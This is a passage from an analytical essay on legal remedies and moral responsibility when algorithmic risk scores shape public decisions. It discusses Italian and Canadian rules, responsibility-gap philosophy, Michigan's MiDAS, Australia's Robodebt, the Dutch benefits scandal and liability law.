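*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) is an exception because the court found fault with the tool itself. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. Its developers had discarded about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps, and the state kept using the formula without adequate testing. People whose budgets fell weren't told enough to work out why or to argue for more. A federal judge held that the system violated due process and ordered the state to fix it. Both American rulings came from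 trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them.

After a 2015 school reform in Italy, software assigned newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Some had to move far from home although lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearby, and nobody could explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers. It accepted that software can improve routine administration, but held that an algorithm used this way is subject to the same rules as any other administrative act, so judges must be able to examine it fully.

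In a second ruling that December, the court set out three principles. First, people must be able to learn that an automated process exists and understand its logic. Second, the algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, so a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. Third, the authority must prevent discrimination, partly by correcting data and methods that could cause it. A company that supplies software used to exercise public power can't plead confidentiality.

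This gives people more than the Houston ruling, which let the method stay secret if the district stopped relying on it. The principles apply at least as well to risk scores, even though the Italian software did not predict anything, because a risk score's logic is usually harder to guess from the result.

### More human involvement where more is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, tries to impose such duties before a federal department starts using a system. The department must complete a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, and the answers place it at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are slight or moderate and probably reversible, software may decide without a person's direct involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, people must be involved at defined points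 and a person must make the final decision. Requirements for outside review and explanation also increase with the level.

Unlike the GDPR's special safeguards, the Canadian directive also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. That makes more sense, since a person who loses her home needs an explanation whether or not an official approved the decision. The directive's weaknesses are that departments assess their own systems and that it is a government policy rather than a statute.

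England and Wales have no general framework of this kind. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, included a project on automated decisions in the public sector in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (September 2025). It called such decisions arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. It considers judicial review poorly suited to them and says the law doesn't settle whether an authority may use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function, as SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports. The project begins with a scoping phase and may recommend legislation. It was under way in April 2026, according to the Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026).

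New Zealand's justice minister has asked the country's Law Commission for a similar review. The commission expected to begin around the middle of 2026, according to its *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The review covers technology that assists decisions as well as technology that makes them. The commission's president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies currently identify legal risks separately and inconsistently, which leads some into poor practice and makes others needlessly cautious.

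### One refused benefit

In a hypothetical case, a claimant, B, applies to an English council for help with her rent. Under the statute, an official must pay if she is satisfied that the claimant's income is below a limit and that the claimant lives at the address. Software gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the council's policy is to refuse any claim that scores 70 or above unless there is good reason to pay it. B's claim scores 74, partly because her pay is irregular and partly because an earlier tenant at her address committed fraud. The official sees the score and refuses the claim. B receives a letter saying that her claim "did not meet verification requirements".

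The official made a decision even under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, because she reached a conclusion and sent it. If she had refused fifty flagged claims with one click, B could argue that nobody had decided her claim.

The official had to be satisfied about B's income and address, but was satisfied only that the software had flagged the claim. That is close to the housing minister's mistake in *Lavender*. The council would point to the exception in its policy, and B's lawyer would ask how often officials use it. If the council has paid none of the last 900 claims above 70, officials are not using the exception in practice, and the policy fetters their discretion. If it has paid 60 of them, the policy is probably lawful, though B could still argue that nobody looked for a good reason to make an exception in her case.

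The earlier tenant's fraud has no bearing on whether B qualifies. It might justify checking her claim, but not refusing it. Irregular pay is relevant to B's income, but it is a weak sign of dishonesty because she works shifts. If the software shows only the total score of 74, the official can't tell how much of it comes from the earlier tenant's fraud.

B's best argument may be that the official never asked for payslips. Since the score was the only evidence against B, a court could well find that no reasonable official would have thought they had enough information. B would find it harder to win by arguing that the council had never tested the software on shift workers, because she would have to show that this omission made the refusal irrational. But under a statute like the one in *Ewert*, she would need to show only that the council had reason to doubt the software's accuracy and had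 not taken reasonable steps to check it.

B also had no chance to explain her shifts or to say that she had never met the earlier tenant. She can't tell from the letter which requirement she failed, so she can't correct a mistake or judge whether to appeal.

The official could have avoided most of these problems by treating the score as a reason to ask for payslips and a tenancy agreement, and then basing the decision on those documents. If B challenged the refusal, she would probably win. The court would normally quash it and send the claim back to the council, which could lawfully refuse it again if her payslips showed too high an income. But the letter doesn't mention a score, so B may never learn that there was one to challenge.

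## Can responsibility fall between the official and the machine?

If B challenges the refusal of her rent claim, a court can cancel the refusal without finding that anyone behaved badly. Whether anyone did is a moral question, and a score makes it harder to answer because each person who contributed to the decision may have only part of the control and knowledge that blame usually requires.

Suppose Defendant A never missed a hearing. A clerk opened the file of someone with the same name and mistakenly recorded a missed hearing for A, which raised A's score from 3 to 5, the county's threshold for "high risk". The report recommended holding A. The judge, who had ten minutes for the case, agreed, and A spent three weeks in jail before a lawyer found the mistake.

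Asking who is responsible for those three weeks can mean asking who caused them, who is to blame, who owes A an explanation, or who owes A repair, such as a corrected record and compensation for lost wages. These questions can have different answers. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes them an account of what happened. Someone who did nothing at all can owe repair, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and so overlook the other kinds of responsibility.

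### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that to be blamed for an act, a person must have had control over it and known the relevant facts. But ignorance or lack of control does not excuse her if it was her own fault. We blame a drunk driver even if he was unable to steer, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

A's judge had full legal control over the order, but she knew less than it seemed. If her report showed only the total, she could not tell from it whether a score of 5 included a false entry. Clerks also gave judges false records long before scores existed, but a judge who read that A had missed a hearing could at least ask about it. The clerk could have found out the truth but had no say in whether A went to jail. The developer, who had never heard of A, chose how many points a missed hearing was worth.

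### Machines that learn

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that some machines leave nobody who meets both conditions. Traditionally, he wrote, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. This breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a machine has to make mistakes to learn. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

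Most risk scores don't come from machines of this kind. A's points table stays the same until someone changes it, and anyone can check the sum. Matthias says that errors in a conventional program are always the fault of the programmer, who can find and fix them. A secret formula doesn't create his responsibility gap either, since Northpointe knows how COMPAS weighs its factors. A court that bought learning software could also require that the software not change between tests.

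Matthias considered having a human expert verify a machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejected this for his example, cancer diagnosis in remote areas, because the machine was meant for places without an expert. A courtroom has an expert, the judge, so most legal systems have adopted this solution. But a judge would need to verify an entry in a database, and her expertise is in law.

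### Many hands

The difficulty in A's case comes from the organisation rather than the technology. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* points out that looking for a single culprit can then make things worse, by scapegoating one person and hiding what is wrong with the system.

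In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) lists four barriers to holding anyone to account for what computers do: many hands, the belief that bugs are inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. All four could appear in A's county. The clerk could say that mistakes happen, the judge could say that the system rated A high-risk, and the developer's contract could disclaim any responsibility for how courts used the tool.

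None of these is a good excuse as it stands. Mistakes happen, which is a reason to check for them, and a judge who cites the system still has to explain why she trusted it.

### The nearest human

Sometimes the blame lands on one person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

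One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had put off repairing filters that kept clogging. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made the wrong correction. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

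Elish notes that American aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as software took over more of the flying. Similarly, laws that reserve a decision to a judge don't reduce her formal responsibility when a tool takes over part of the work.

A judge is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, though, because she has far more authority than a plant operator. She can also cite the score in her defence. Whether she is blamed also depends on which mistake she makes. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and wrongful detentions rarely make the news the way wrongful releases do. In a case like A's, the clerk is more exposed to blame than the judge.

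### Somebody chose the tool

Sceptics deny that technology creates a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does because she is in command, even if she doesn't choose each target. More generally, somebody always decided to build a tool, buy it, trust it or leave it untested.

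This reply is a strong answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for anything. Canada's prison service, for example, could have tested whether its tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. But an official who bought the county's software carefully might have done nothing wrong in A's case.

The official can still be responsible for the number of mistakes, even if she could not have foreseen this one. Suppose the county's clerks score 40 people a day on five questions, 250 days a year. If one in 1,000 of those 50,000 answers is wrong, there will be about 50 wrong answers a year. An official who expects that many can pay for a second check, and if she decides against one to save money, she has chosen to run the risk. Matthias thinks such statistical knowledge doesn't help to decide who is responsible, because it can't guarantee against any particular error, but that seems wrong for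 an institution.

Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault. A's detention required the false entry, a threshold no higher than 5 and the judge's order, so each person who contributed one of these may have to answer for the detention in full. None of them is excused because others also contributed.

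Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone to account and arbitrary to single someone out. The dilemma is milder in a county court than in a car accident involving hundreds of engineers, since A has only a few people or bodies to question. A more serious problem is that answers from people who are not at fault may be worth little. The lorry driver can truthfully say that he did his best, and everyone in A's case might say the same. Kiener leaves room for blame if their answers reveal a fault, but somebody needs the power to investigate whether they do.

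Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps. When every option means a serious moral loss, leaving the choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. Deciding how many harmless people to jail to prevent one violent crime may be such a choice. But ticking the wrong box is a mistake rather than a tragic choice, and sparing officials the burden of A's case would leave A with nobody to complain to.

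### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps by specifying the kind of control people need. They start from autonomous weapons but intend their theory to apply more widely. It covers everyone who designs or uses a system, not only the person who reviews its output. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, since a person in the loop may only press a button when a light comes on.

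Their first condition, tracking, requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts behind those reasons. If the facts were different, the result should change accordingly. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

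Suppose a judge has ten minutes and a score whose calculation is secret. She can help the court track reasons that the software ignores, such as A's care for a little brother, and ten minutes may be enough for that if A's lawyer raises it. But it isn't enough to find a false entry behind the total, so the court fails to track the facts that the score is supposed to represent.

The judge also fails the tracing condition. She knows that people will hold her to account, but she can't understand the tool because she can't see its formula. The developer understands the tool but may see its use as the judge's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in the army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. More time per case would not solve the judge's problem, but publishing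 the formula and training her to read it might.

The judge's responsibility might be traced to an earlier choice, like the drunk driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this possible. A judge who chose to use a secret score for years without asking how it worked has neglected that duty. If the legislature requires her to consider the score, she has a better excuse, and much of the responsibility lies with the legislature.

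The theory doesn't specify whose reasons a system must track. Louisiana's parole rule carries out the legislators' policy, so it might count as under meaningful human control even though it overrides the parole board. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still serve bad aims.

### Who owes A what

A's case is easier than that of the secret score because the county's points table is public. The clerk controlled the entry and could have compared dates of birth. If she was careless, she deserves some blame, but less if she had three minutes per file and could search only by name. She owes A an honest account and a prompt correction. According to an article on AIhub, people in her position also prevent failures through unseen work, and the technology gets the credit. If she had quietly fixed 200 bad records that year, the county's figures would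 show a reliable tool and one clerical error.

The developer controlled the weights and the software. The missed-hearing box was the only one that could have put A over the threshold with a single wrong tick, because it adds two points. Every other box adds one, which would have taken A from 3 to 4, still below the threshold. The developer could have worked this out for any threshold and made the software require a case number before accepting a missed hearing. It owes A an explanation for letting an unverified tick count double, though not for the clerk's mistake. If it warned the county to verify that answer, most of the fault lies with the county.

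The court administration probably had the most useful combination of control and knowledge. It chose the software, the workload and the layout of the report, and I expect it knew how often staff made mistakes. Checking every missed hearing against the court's own records would have taken little work, because the court creates those records. If the administration never considered this, it is more to blame than a clerk who made an ordinary slip. It owes A an explanation and a remedy, and should look for other people with the same mistake in their files.

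The legislature allowed judges to use scores and set the courts' budget. Its members could not have known about A, but they could have required every report to list the answers behind the score and given defendants a right to correct them. They owe it to the public to justify the law they passed, and to change it if such mistakes turn out to be common. The problem of many hands arises here too, since each member cast only one vote.

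The judge made the order, and nobody else in the room could have sent A home. If the report listed the five answers, as PSA reports must, she could have asked A about the missed hearing. Failing to ask would be a fault, though a small one if the lawyer also said nothing. If the report showed only the total, she could still have asked which answers produced it. Either way, she must give A her reasons and reconsider as soon as she learns of the mistake. If she saw the corrected record and left A in jail because the software had rated A "high risk", she would be plainly to blame, whoever had caused the original error.

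The one person who knew from the start that the entry was wrong was A, who had no control over any of it.

### What naming the judge achieves

Requiring a human decision-maker guarantees that someone is formally responsible for A's detention. This matters because A needs a person who can be asked for reasons and who can order A's release. Being responsible may also make the judge more careful, as participants in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation were when they were held accountable for accuracy.

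But the requirement makes the official responsible without ensuring that she has the control and knowledge that would make it fair to blame her. China's rule that the person who decides a case is ultimately responsible for it has this weakness if that person can't examine the tool. Making her responsible can also give everyone else an excuse. A developer of court software could tell A, as SCHUFA told OQ, that it only supplied information.

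To ensure responsibility, the law would have to give the other parties their own duties and give the judge the means to carry out hers. Even then, A might be unable to enforce any of these duties, because the law often protects judges and agencies from lawsuits. In A's county, the most useful change would be to list the five answers in the report, which would cost little, so that the judge could read them aloud and ask A whether they were true.

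## Who can be made to pay or put things right?

Defendant A spent three weeks in jail because a clerk recorded somebody else's missed hearing in A's record. Once A's lawyer proves the mistake, a court can correct the record and order A's release. Getting compensation for the lost wages or the time in jail is much harder. People and agencies can deserve blame and still owe nothing in law, and everyone who contributed to A's detention has a different legal defence.

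### Judges

American judges don't have to pay damages for their judicial acts, however bad. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana mother had asked a judge to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter. He signed the petition without holding a hearing, appointing a lawyer for the girl or telling her about it. She went into the operation believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She sued after she married and learned that she had been sterilised. The US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune because approving petitions is a judicial act and no law had clearly taken that power away from his court.

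A judge who detained A because of a false score would be immune from a lawsuit. The usual justification for immunity is that every case has a loser, and a judge who feared lawsuits would decide cases to protect herself. This argument is convincing for bail. Without immunity, the family of someone killed by a released defendant could also sue, probably for far more than A could, which would give judges one more reason to fear releasing someone.

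People who can't sue the judge can appeal. An appeal is a real remedy for someone with a long sentence, like Eric Loomis, but A would probably be out of jail before an appeals court ruled. Most federal appeals courts also give parole board members immunity when they grant or refuse parole.

In Europe the state sometimes pays instead. The European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained in breach of its article on liberty a right to compensation, and British courts can award it even when a judge caused the breach in good faith. But the European Court of Human Rights generally treats detention under a mistaken court order as lawful unless the order had a serious flaw, so A might have no claim against a judge who acted within her powers but relied on a false entry.

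Germany mostly avoids the problem. If prosecutors drop a case or a court acquits the defendant, the state normally pays a flat rate for each day in custody, which legislators set at €75 in 2020, plus proven financial losses. A would receive €1,575 and the lost wages without having to show that anyone had made a mistake. But if the court convicted A of the car break-in, the three weeks would normally count towards the sentence, and A would get no money for the false score.

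### The clerk and the county

A might sue the clerk under section 1983, the American statute that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. But opening the wrong file is careless, and carelessness alone doesn't violate due process. The Supreme Court held this in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), where a prisoner had slipped on a pillow that a deputy left on the stairs.

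The county is not liable under section 1983 merely because it employed the clerk. A would have to show that the county's own policy or custom caused the violation, for example that managers knew their clerks often confused people with the same name and did nothing. If the clerk worked for the state, A could not recover damages from the employer under section 1983 at all. A could try a negligence claim under state law, but states often protect their agencies from such claims too.

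English law makes compensation easier to get for unlawful detention, because the claimant need not prove fault. In 2000 the House of Lords upheld an award of £5,000 to Michelle Evans, whose prison had released her 59 days late. The governor was liable for false imprisonment even though he had calculated her release date as earlier court rulings required. The same rule would help a prisoner if a prison's software miscalculated a release date, but not A, whose detention was authorised by a court order.

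### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The largest tests of what a government owes have involved unemployment and welfare benefits. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used fixed rules instead of risk scores, but it shows what happens when an agency treats a flag as proof.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS both accused people of unemployment fraud and found them guilty of it. Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes how MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks. If someone received benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March, MiDAS would treat them as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits.

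MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. One question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". Another offered eight possible reasons why the person had believed she was entitled to benefits. Choosing "I needed the money" led automatically to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply within ten days. Failure to reply was the most common reason for such findings, because the agency often wrote to old addresses.

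The penalty was four times the benefit, plus interest of 1% a month. In Batchelder's example, a person who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. Patti Cahoo discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a partial check, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported at the time. Batchelder noted that others had since questioned the figure. A later, fuller review is a better guide. In it, the State of Michigan re-examined 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and that nobody had appealed, and reversed 85% of them. It also examined 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. It reversed 44% of those, according to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association.

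Comparing the two rates isn't a fair test of human review, because the software may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. Still, the 44% rate represents almost 10,000 fraud findings that people had confirmed and the agency later withdrew.

### Suing the supervisors and the state

Cahoo and three other claimants sued two of the agency's supervisors, among others, under section 1983. The supervisors relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established.

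In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the case proceed, because the law plainly forbade an agency to cut off benefits without notice and a hearing. By 2023 the evidence showed that the state had taken these four people's tax refunds or wages, or refused them new benefits, months or years after sending notices that explained how to appeal. It had not cut off benefits that any of them was still receiving. Two of the three judges could find no earlier case that clearly condemned this procedure, so the supervisors won. The majority said it would have decided the same way if staff had done everything by hand, although it also thought that letting a program make findings of fraud made no sense.

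Batchelder would have let a jury decide. She pointed out that many letters never arrived, and that auditors found the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its helpline. The majority replied that nobody had linked the two supervisors to those failures, so the problem of many hands served as a legal defence. Claims against two contractors that had worked on MiDAS were still pending when the court ruled.

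A separate case succeeded against the state itself. The agency had told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested, but it took his tax refund. It later accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. The agency argued that he could not sue for damages because unemployment law already gave him other remedies.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. They cannot do so if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if that branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state is also responsible for what its employees do, whether or not they were following a policy. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages.

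The ruling helps people in Michigan, but it interprets only that state's constitution. Earlier that year, by contrast, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Egbert v. Boule* had nearly ended the practice of inferring a right to damages from the federal constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains.

Michigan then settled for $20 million. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, and that about 3,200 people had joined. The settlement averages about $6,250 per person before legal fees. The computer had generated accusations against about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The cutoff reflects a rule that people must act within six months of their loss, which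 is hard on anyone who never received the letters.

The state had already promised $20.8 million in refunds after its own review. The agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it was using MiDAS, almost four times the refunds and the settlement combined. Some of that money may have come from cases of real fraud, but the refunds and settlement alone would not make a similar system look like a bad investment to a budget office.

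In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a settlement that made the end of automatic fraud findings binding. This remedy, which cost almost nothing, was the most valuable one for future claimants.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt compared the income welfare recipients reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and received benefits in the second would seem to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded money back, even though by law benefits depended on what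 a person had actually earned in each fortnight.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful, and the next year it settled a class action. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the rest. It also paid A$112 million, but this was roughly the interest on the money it had held, so people got almost nothing for their distress.

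The figure was low partly because the claimants had little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Under Australian law, they needed such evidence to prove misfeasance in public office, which means that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded her powers and caused harm. A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents, found such evidence. In its 2023 report, the Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and described internal legal advice from 2014 that had warned against averaging. The claimants reopened their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

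The second payment was more than four times the first, although the harm was the same. Only the evidence had changed, and ordinary claimants could not have obtained it. This supports giving an independent body the power to investigate when a scoring tool fails.

Few officials have been punished for the scheme. The public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct, but those who had already left could not be dismissed. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

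### The Dutch benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims an official should examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), foreign nationality could raise a parent's score, and the official got no explanation for a high score. Parents who had made small errors often had to repay a whole year's benefit or more. The highest administrative court upheld this harsh rule until 2019, so appeals did little good.

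Prosecutors declined to charge the Dutch tax authority because the state is immune from prosecution under Dutch law, and the main remedy was political. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Wronged parents receive a flat €30,000 and can claim more if they prove larger losses. Australia's Royal Commission considered a compensation scheme but rejected it because people's circumstances varied too much. A flat payment is a reasonable answer to that problem. It overpays some families and underpays others, but nobody has to prove what a score contributed to a decision years earlier, which may be impossible. Claims for larger losses have taken much longer.

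### Suing the developer of the PSA

June Rodgers's son was killed in New Jersey, allegedly by a man whom a court had released a few days earlier to await trial. She sued the foundation behind the PSA under product liability law, which requires a manufacturer to pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), three Third Circuit judges held that the PSA is not a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, which Rodgers did not contest, and because it is a formula, not a physical object or anything like one. The judges added that making people strictly liable for spreading ideas and recommendations would raise serious free-speech concerns.

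Only the second reason would protect Northpointe, which sells COMPAS. The decision isn't binding precedent, and it doesn't address whether a developer could be liable for negligence.

Even if the PSA had been a product, Rodgers would still have had to show that it caused her son's death, and the trial judge held that she had not plausibly done so. The court observed that the tool "merely informs" a judge's decision, according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), by Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor. The rule that a person must decide can therefore protect the developer, who can say that the judge who made the decision caused the harm. Since that judge is immune, the person harmed may have nobody to sue.

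### Treating software as a product

The European Union has largely settled that software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software and AI systems, and developers can be liable as manufacturers. Bird & Bird's *Legal Alert* notes that member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* adds that the directive covers only products placed on the market after that date, so most of today's risk tools remain under the old rules.

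The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The developer stays fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act contributed to the harm, so a judge's involvement would not by itself reduce what the developer owes.

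These rules would suit a dispute over a secret formula, but they apply only to certain kinds of damage: death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. They don't cover lost liberty. Under the directive's preamble, purely economic loss, such as a refused benefit, doesn't trigger liability by itself, and neither do discrimination or invasions of privacy. If A became clinically depressed in jail, A could claim for the depression but not for the three weeks spent there.

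Liability could distort how developers build risk tools. A family like the Rodgerses could claim for a death that followed too low a score, whereas most people jailed because of too high a score could claim nothing. A developer worried about liability would then have a reason to make its scores harsher. The effect may be small, because the family would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the death.

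Britain is considering similar reforms. The current regime normally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers (summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). In October the Law Commission's *Product liability* project proposed to treat software and AI systems as products, however they are delivered, and to let courts presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

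The main proposals would also extend compensation to psychiatric harm, lost data, and property that people use both privately and at work. They don't add lost liberty or refused benefits, so people in A's position would gain about as little as under the EU directive.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue those at fault for harm involving AI. National law would have determined which kinds of damage they could claim for. If a company or agency had broken certain duties, such as those in the AI Act, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

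People harmed by risk scores lost less than that suggests, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that tracing such harm to a human act is no harder than if no AI had been involved. Evidence from courts suggests otherwise, since even the randomised trial in Dane County couldn't show which bail decisions the PSA had changed.

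### Who bears the cost in Britain

A developer can also pass the cost to its customer by contract. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that developers have "far too much freedom" to do this. It argued that organisations that deploy AI are often less powerful than developers and less able to spot risks, and that the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it.

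The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill that would require everyone in the supply chain to check high-risk systems for threats to human rights, to a degree that depends on their role. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that British law currently applies mainly when someone deploys a system, which leaves users responsible rather than designers. The government made no commitments by its deadline to reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

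The committee's principle is a good one, but it doesn't always place responsibility on the developer. A small council that buys a fraud tool may have no way to inspect it, whereas a justice ministry can refuse to sign a contract that disclaims liability. Some governments build their own tools, as Louisiana's corrections department did with a university. In A's county, the court administration was in the best position to prevent the error.

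The Taskforce thinks existing English law can handle most harms from AI, mainly through contracts and negligence law. It says developers of narrow, task-specific applications, which would include most risk tools, may often owe a duty of care. But the person scored has no contract with the developer, and negligence law seldom compensates for a purely economic loss such as a refused benefit.

### Damages under the GDPR

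Data-protection law covers more kinds of harm. Under article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because an organisation broke the regulation can claim compensation. The Law Enforcement Directive provides a similar right against police forces and prisons. In 2023 the CJEU held that claimants under the GDPR must have suffered actual damage, however minor. Someone who lost a loan or a benefit because of an unlawful automated decision could therefore claim compensation for both the financial loss and the distress.

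Claimants must still prove that the breach caused their loss, and a person who would have been refused anyway may get little. They can also claim only against organisations that process personal data. That could include SCHUFA, which calculates scores itself, but usually not a company that sells software for a court to run on its own computers. A regulator's fine does not compensate the people harmed. The money from Uber's €825 million fine, for example, would go to the Dutch state rather than to the drivers.

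### Remedies by role

| Role | Duty | Remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or parole board member | Decide lawfully on the evidence | Appeal or a new hearing; in parts of Europe, compensation from the state | Immune from damages, and appeals are slow |
| Clerk or official | Record facts correctly and follow a fair procedure | Correction of the record; personal damages in serious cases | Carelessness isn't enough under section 1983, and qualified immunity covers new situations |
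| Agency or government that deploys the tool | Check that the tool works, and give notice and a hearing | Refunds, a settlement or a public compensation scheme | State immunity, short deadlines and evidence that only the government holds |
| Developer | Supply a tool without defects and warn of its limits | Product liability or negligence | The tool may not count as a product, and lost liberty and refused benefits are rarely covered |
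| Organisation that processes the data | Comply with data-protection law | Damages under the GDPR | The person must prove a breach, a loss and a link between them |
| Legislature | Write fair rules and repair the ones that fail | A new law or a compensation scheme | Nobody can sue it for damages, so it must choose to act |
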